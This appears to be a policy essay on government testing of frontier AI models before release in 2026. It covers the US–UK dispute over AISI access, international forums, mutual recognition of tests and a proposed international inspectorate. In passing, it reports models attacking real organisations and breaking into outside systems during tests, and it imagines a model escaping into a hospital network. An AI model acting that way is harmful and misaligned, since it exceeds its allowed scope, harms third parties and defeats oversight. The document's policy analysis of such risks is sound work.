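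On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment. At the launch it had said it was working with the US government to give more partners in the US and abroad access "as quickly as possible".

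On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the Claude launch was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The White House dropped the request within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) carried the first report, from the Telegraph, on 12 October. Later that day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI would keep its early access. The Telegraph credited the reversal to his lobbying behind the scenes, while Narayan credited a recent summit at which King Charles brought together ministers and technology executives. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the restored access also covers Google DeepMind.

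Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but would not promise that this would last. He told Bloomberg, "When you’re reliant on someone else’s technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Britain regained access through persuasion and has no legal right to insist on it if a future request comes from a less friendly official.

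AISI has since published the results of its hardest cyber test on two OpenAI models. OpenAI let AISI switch off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. AISI expects to test other laboratories' models. The latest British budget added £500 million for a package that includes frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

### Whether the American reason holds up

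A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers are American companies and that the White House had taken the same approach with "every new frontier model".

The need to secure systems first is a good reason to delay a wide release, but a weaker reason to keep a model from a friendly government's testers. Testers normally use the model through an interface, and their work would expose an American power station only if someone stole a login or misused what the model found. American officials might worry about misuse because the National Cyber Security Centre, which supports AISI, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But the United States and Britain already share some of their most sensitive intelligence.

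During AISI's July test, Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until about the end of September. AISI would therefore not have run its most dangerous tests on Mythos 5.1 for most of the dispute anyway. The White House could reasonably have cited the July attacks and asked for proof of better security before AISI received the next model. That would have been a better argument than the one its official gave.

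The claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with AISI's access to Mythos Preview in April and to Astra in September, unless American testers had finished with both models first. That is possible, but testing second could leave AISI too little time before release. For example, if the American review takes the full 30 days in the executive order, AISI needs another 14, and the company launches on day 31, AISI misses its chance to test before release, even though nobody refused it access. If both teams start on the first day, AISI can finish in time without delaying the launch.

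The United States also loses when AISI waits, because AISI could find flaws that CAISI misses. If each agency found 60% of the serious flaws in a model's safeguards and they searched independently, together they would find 84%, because both would miss only 16% (40% of 40%). The gain shrinks if they use the same methods and so miss the same flaws. In their published work with OpenAI in 2025, the two agencies found quite different flaws, which suggests that they do not simply duplicate each other.

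Part of the dispute was about who should oversee AI. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI. President Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Burnham wants common international standards and independent checks. The October reversal settled AISI's access but left this disagreement unresolved.

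### Other governments and the Mythos models

Mythos alarmed financial officials long before the quarrel over AISI. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the risk that someone would use it to attack the financial system. Jones reports that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers".

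Their attention did not give them a way to test the model. Outside Britain, the main known way to get access to it was Project Glasswing, which Anthropic widened in early June to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. A foreign bank in the project could use the model to search its own code for flaws, but its country's finance ministry would still not know how the model performed against banks in general unless somebody told it.

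Foreign access then rose and fell with decisions in Washington and at Anthropic:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Known access for foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | AISI, for testing |
| Early June | Mythos models, through Glasswing | Organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | None, after the export order |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Foreign staff of Anthropic and of exempted American organisations |
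| July | Mythos 5 | AISI again, for testing |
| Early September | Mythos 5.1 | Not offered to foreign organisations at launch |

The partial reopening in late June gave access to American firms that South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) calls "trusted". In September the technology site tbreak told readers in the United Arab Emirates that they could use Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1. An ally that had planned its defences around a Mythos model could have lost access twice in three months without having done anything to cause it.

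The European Union has a stronger legal position than Britain, because the Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. But the EU's law mainly covers models on the European market, and Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. European officials who want to examine such a model before it reaches Europe may have to rely on the developer to grant access voluntarily, as other governments do.

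Many governments could manage without access to the model itself. A central bank with no AI testers would gain little from access. A trustworthy account of what the model can do to banking software, and early warning of the flaws that banks need to repair, would be more useful to it. Burnham has offered to open AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help with both. However, AISI can pass on a company's secrets only if the company agrees, and the events of September show that the company may ask Washington first.

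### What the network of institutes shares

Governments with AI institutes have a network for sharing information. They launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia, France, Kenya and the European Commission. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

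The members mainly share methods. In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same kinds of test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in how a team sets up a test can change the score. Later exercises covered more languages, and then AI agents that might leak private information or help with fraud. This work is useful because if two countries' institutes get different scores for the same model, neither government can rely on the other's results until somebody finds out why.

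Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 four months before that first exercise, so every member could already download the model. But a developer gives a particular institute access to an unreleased model under a confidential agreement, and that institute cannot share its access with other members. Members also keep classified results to themselves. An institute may therefore learn from the network how to test for hacking skill without learning how the newest American model scored.

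Two countries with close ties can do more. Britain and the United States signed a separate agreement on joint testing in April 2024. But that agreement was also voluntary, and the White House still made its request in September 2026.

### What the international forums say

Several forums have produced or proposed texts on AI, and they differ a good deal in what they say about models before release.

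| Forum | On models before release | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Companies should look for risks "prior to and throughout their deployment and placement on the market" | The G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Companies follow the code voluntarily |
| India summit, February 2026 | A general wish for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China |
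| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Six countries and ten companies |
| UN Secretary-General, 23 November 2026 | A global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | A proposal to all countries |
| Britain's G20 plan, 30 November 2026 | Independent experts "can check developers are managing those risks" | A proposal for the G20's large economies |

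The G7 code is the most specific about timing and calls for outside tests as well as a company's own. It does not state who should run the outside tests or what result a model must achieve. Since 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has collected companies' own accounts of how they follow the code, so readers can compare them.

India's summit attracted far more countries, but its declaration sets lower expectations for them. The companies there voluntarily promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. Both promises matter to countries whose languages developers neglect, but governments learn nothing from either about whether an upcoming model can break into their hospitals' computer systems.

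The signatories of President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories committed to outside testing only "where appropriate", so a company in a hurry may decide that it is inappropriate. On paper, the companies at Seoul promised more in 2024, when each agreed to define an intolerable level of risk and not to deploy a model that exceeded it.

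António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants countries to develop the global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel assesses existing research and has no right to examine companies' models. Governments would have to grant new powers for independent oversight of unreleased models.

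Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham presented four principles on 30 November. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve good purposes. In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham added that the experts would be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

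He was responding partly to a letter from AISI. Its staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and they warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a reason to share test methods, but also not to expect too much of a certificate based on them.

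Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. It works by consensus, so either country can weaken the text. Burnham's demand for independent checks will be difficult to accept for a US administration that has just asked its companies to police themselves. Rapid reporting of incidents may be easier to accept, because Trump's task force has called it "not optional".

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

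China is the other country with companies near the frontier, and neither it nor the United States is likely to show the other an unreleased model. The June export order was based on fear of Chinese and other foreign military intelligence. But the two governments may need to talk quickly when something goes wrong. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

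American companies' models broke into outside systems during tests that year. If one entered a Shanghai hospital's network, Chinese officials might well take it for an attack by the American government. A prompt message through such a channel, explaining that a model had escaped from a company's test and giving the technical details needed to stop it, could prevent retaliation. Chinese officials would have to believe the message, which is more likely if the two governments have already exchanged truthful messages about smaller incidents.

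Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

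That would go further than the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an unwritten promise is easier to deny, and the two sides may already understand it differently. The announced results of the November talks also include nothing on testing models before release. For now, the incident channel looks like the more practical achievement, provided both governments respond when it is used.

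### Accepting each other's tests

Governments could save time by recognising one another's tests. If ten governments each tested a model for two weeks before its release, one after another, the last would finish after 20 weeks. By comparison, Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in under three months. One good test that all ten accepted would take two weeks, and a small country would learn as much as a large one.

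American and European aviation regulators accept much of each other's work when they certify aircraft. But after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, Europe's regulator insisted on its own review before it let the aircraft return to service. A government that gives up its own AI testers altogether cannot do such a review, and without a second opinion, any flaw that the one approved tester misses goes unnoticed everywhere.

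Recognition also requires evidence that other governments can see. The NSA's cyber benchmark is classified, so a foreign regulator that accepted an American verdict would be trusting a test it could not inspect. A close ally with cleared staff might be allowed to inspect it, but Brazil or Indonesia probably would not. A set of common tests from the network would be a more practical basis for recognition, and each government could add secret tests of its own.

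### An international inspectorate

In 2024, Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would monitor safety, promote research and share AI's benefits. Belfield would build it in stages. The national institutes would first run their first tests of frontier models and strengthen their network. The AI summits would then agree on safeguards, and the agency would begin to monitor compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come last.

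To reward countries for joining, a companion treaty would allow only those that complied with the agency's safeguards to import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because few companies are involved. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers.

Inspectors might be able to check for undeclared training runs without seeing what a company is computing. Belfield describes one method for national audits in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve the puzzle in time may be running undeclared training. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which would address much of the concern about commercial secrecy.

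The plan has a technical weakness that has grown since 2024. Belfield assumed that progress would continue to depend heavily on computing power, and accepted that big improvements in algorithms would make his proposals much less compelling. Algorithms have since improved quickly. If the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a training run that needs 50,000 chips for 60 days would need only about 1,400 chips for the same 60 days two years later. Inspectors can find a building with 50,000 chips by its electricity supply, but they would struggle to find 1,400 that way because a cluster of that size would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre.

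An agency could examine the finished models instead, but this would strengthen the security objection. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal material without being able to take the reactor, but someone with enough access to a model could copy it. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, says AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. This could support either side of the argument. A few supervised inspectors may add little to the existing danger, but it would be unwise to give more people access before fixing the security.

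Companies would also worry about inspectors from countries with rival developers. Openness has limits even domestically. The MP Liam Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Embedding experts in the laboratories, as Burnham suggested, would let them examine a model on the company's own computers and see how staff use it before release. Governments would need to rotate these experts, because those who stay too long may adopt the company's point of view.

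Sovereignty is probably the hardest obstacle. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let an international body forbid one of its companies to release a model. They would give up less control to an agency that could only test and report. Belfield himself expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

As a much smaller first step, the testing government could send its partners a short confidential notice before a frontier release. The notice would name the dangers testers had looked for, give the results in broad terms, state how much time and access the testers had, and list any repairs other countries should make. It would not reveal the weights or the classified tasks. Such a notice would have given Britain useful information about Mythos 5.1 in September, and a finance ministry without its own testers could act on it. The testing government could still leave out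 anything that embarrassed it or its companies, so partners with their own institutes would have good reason to keep asking for the model.
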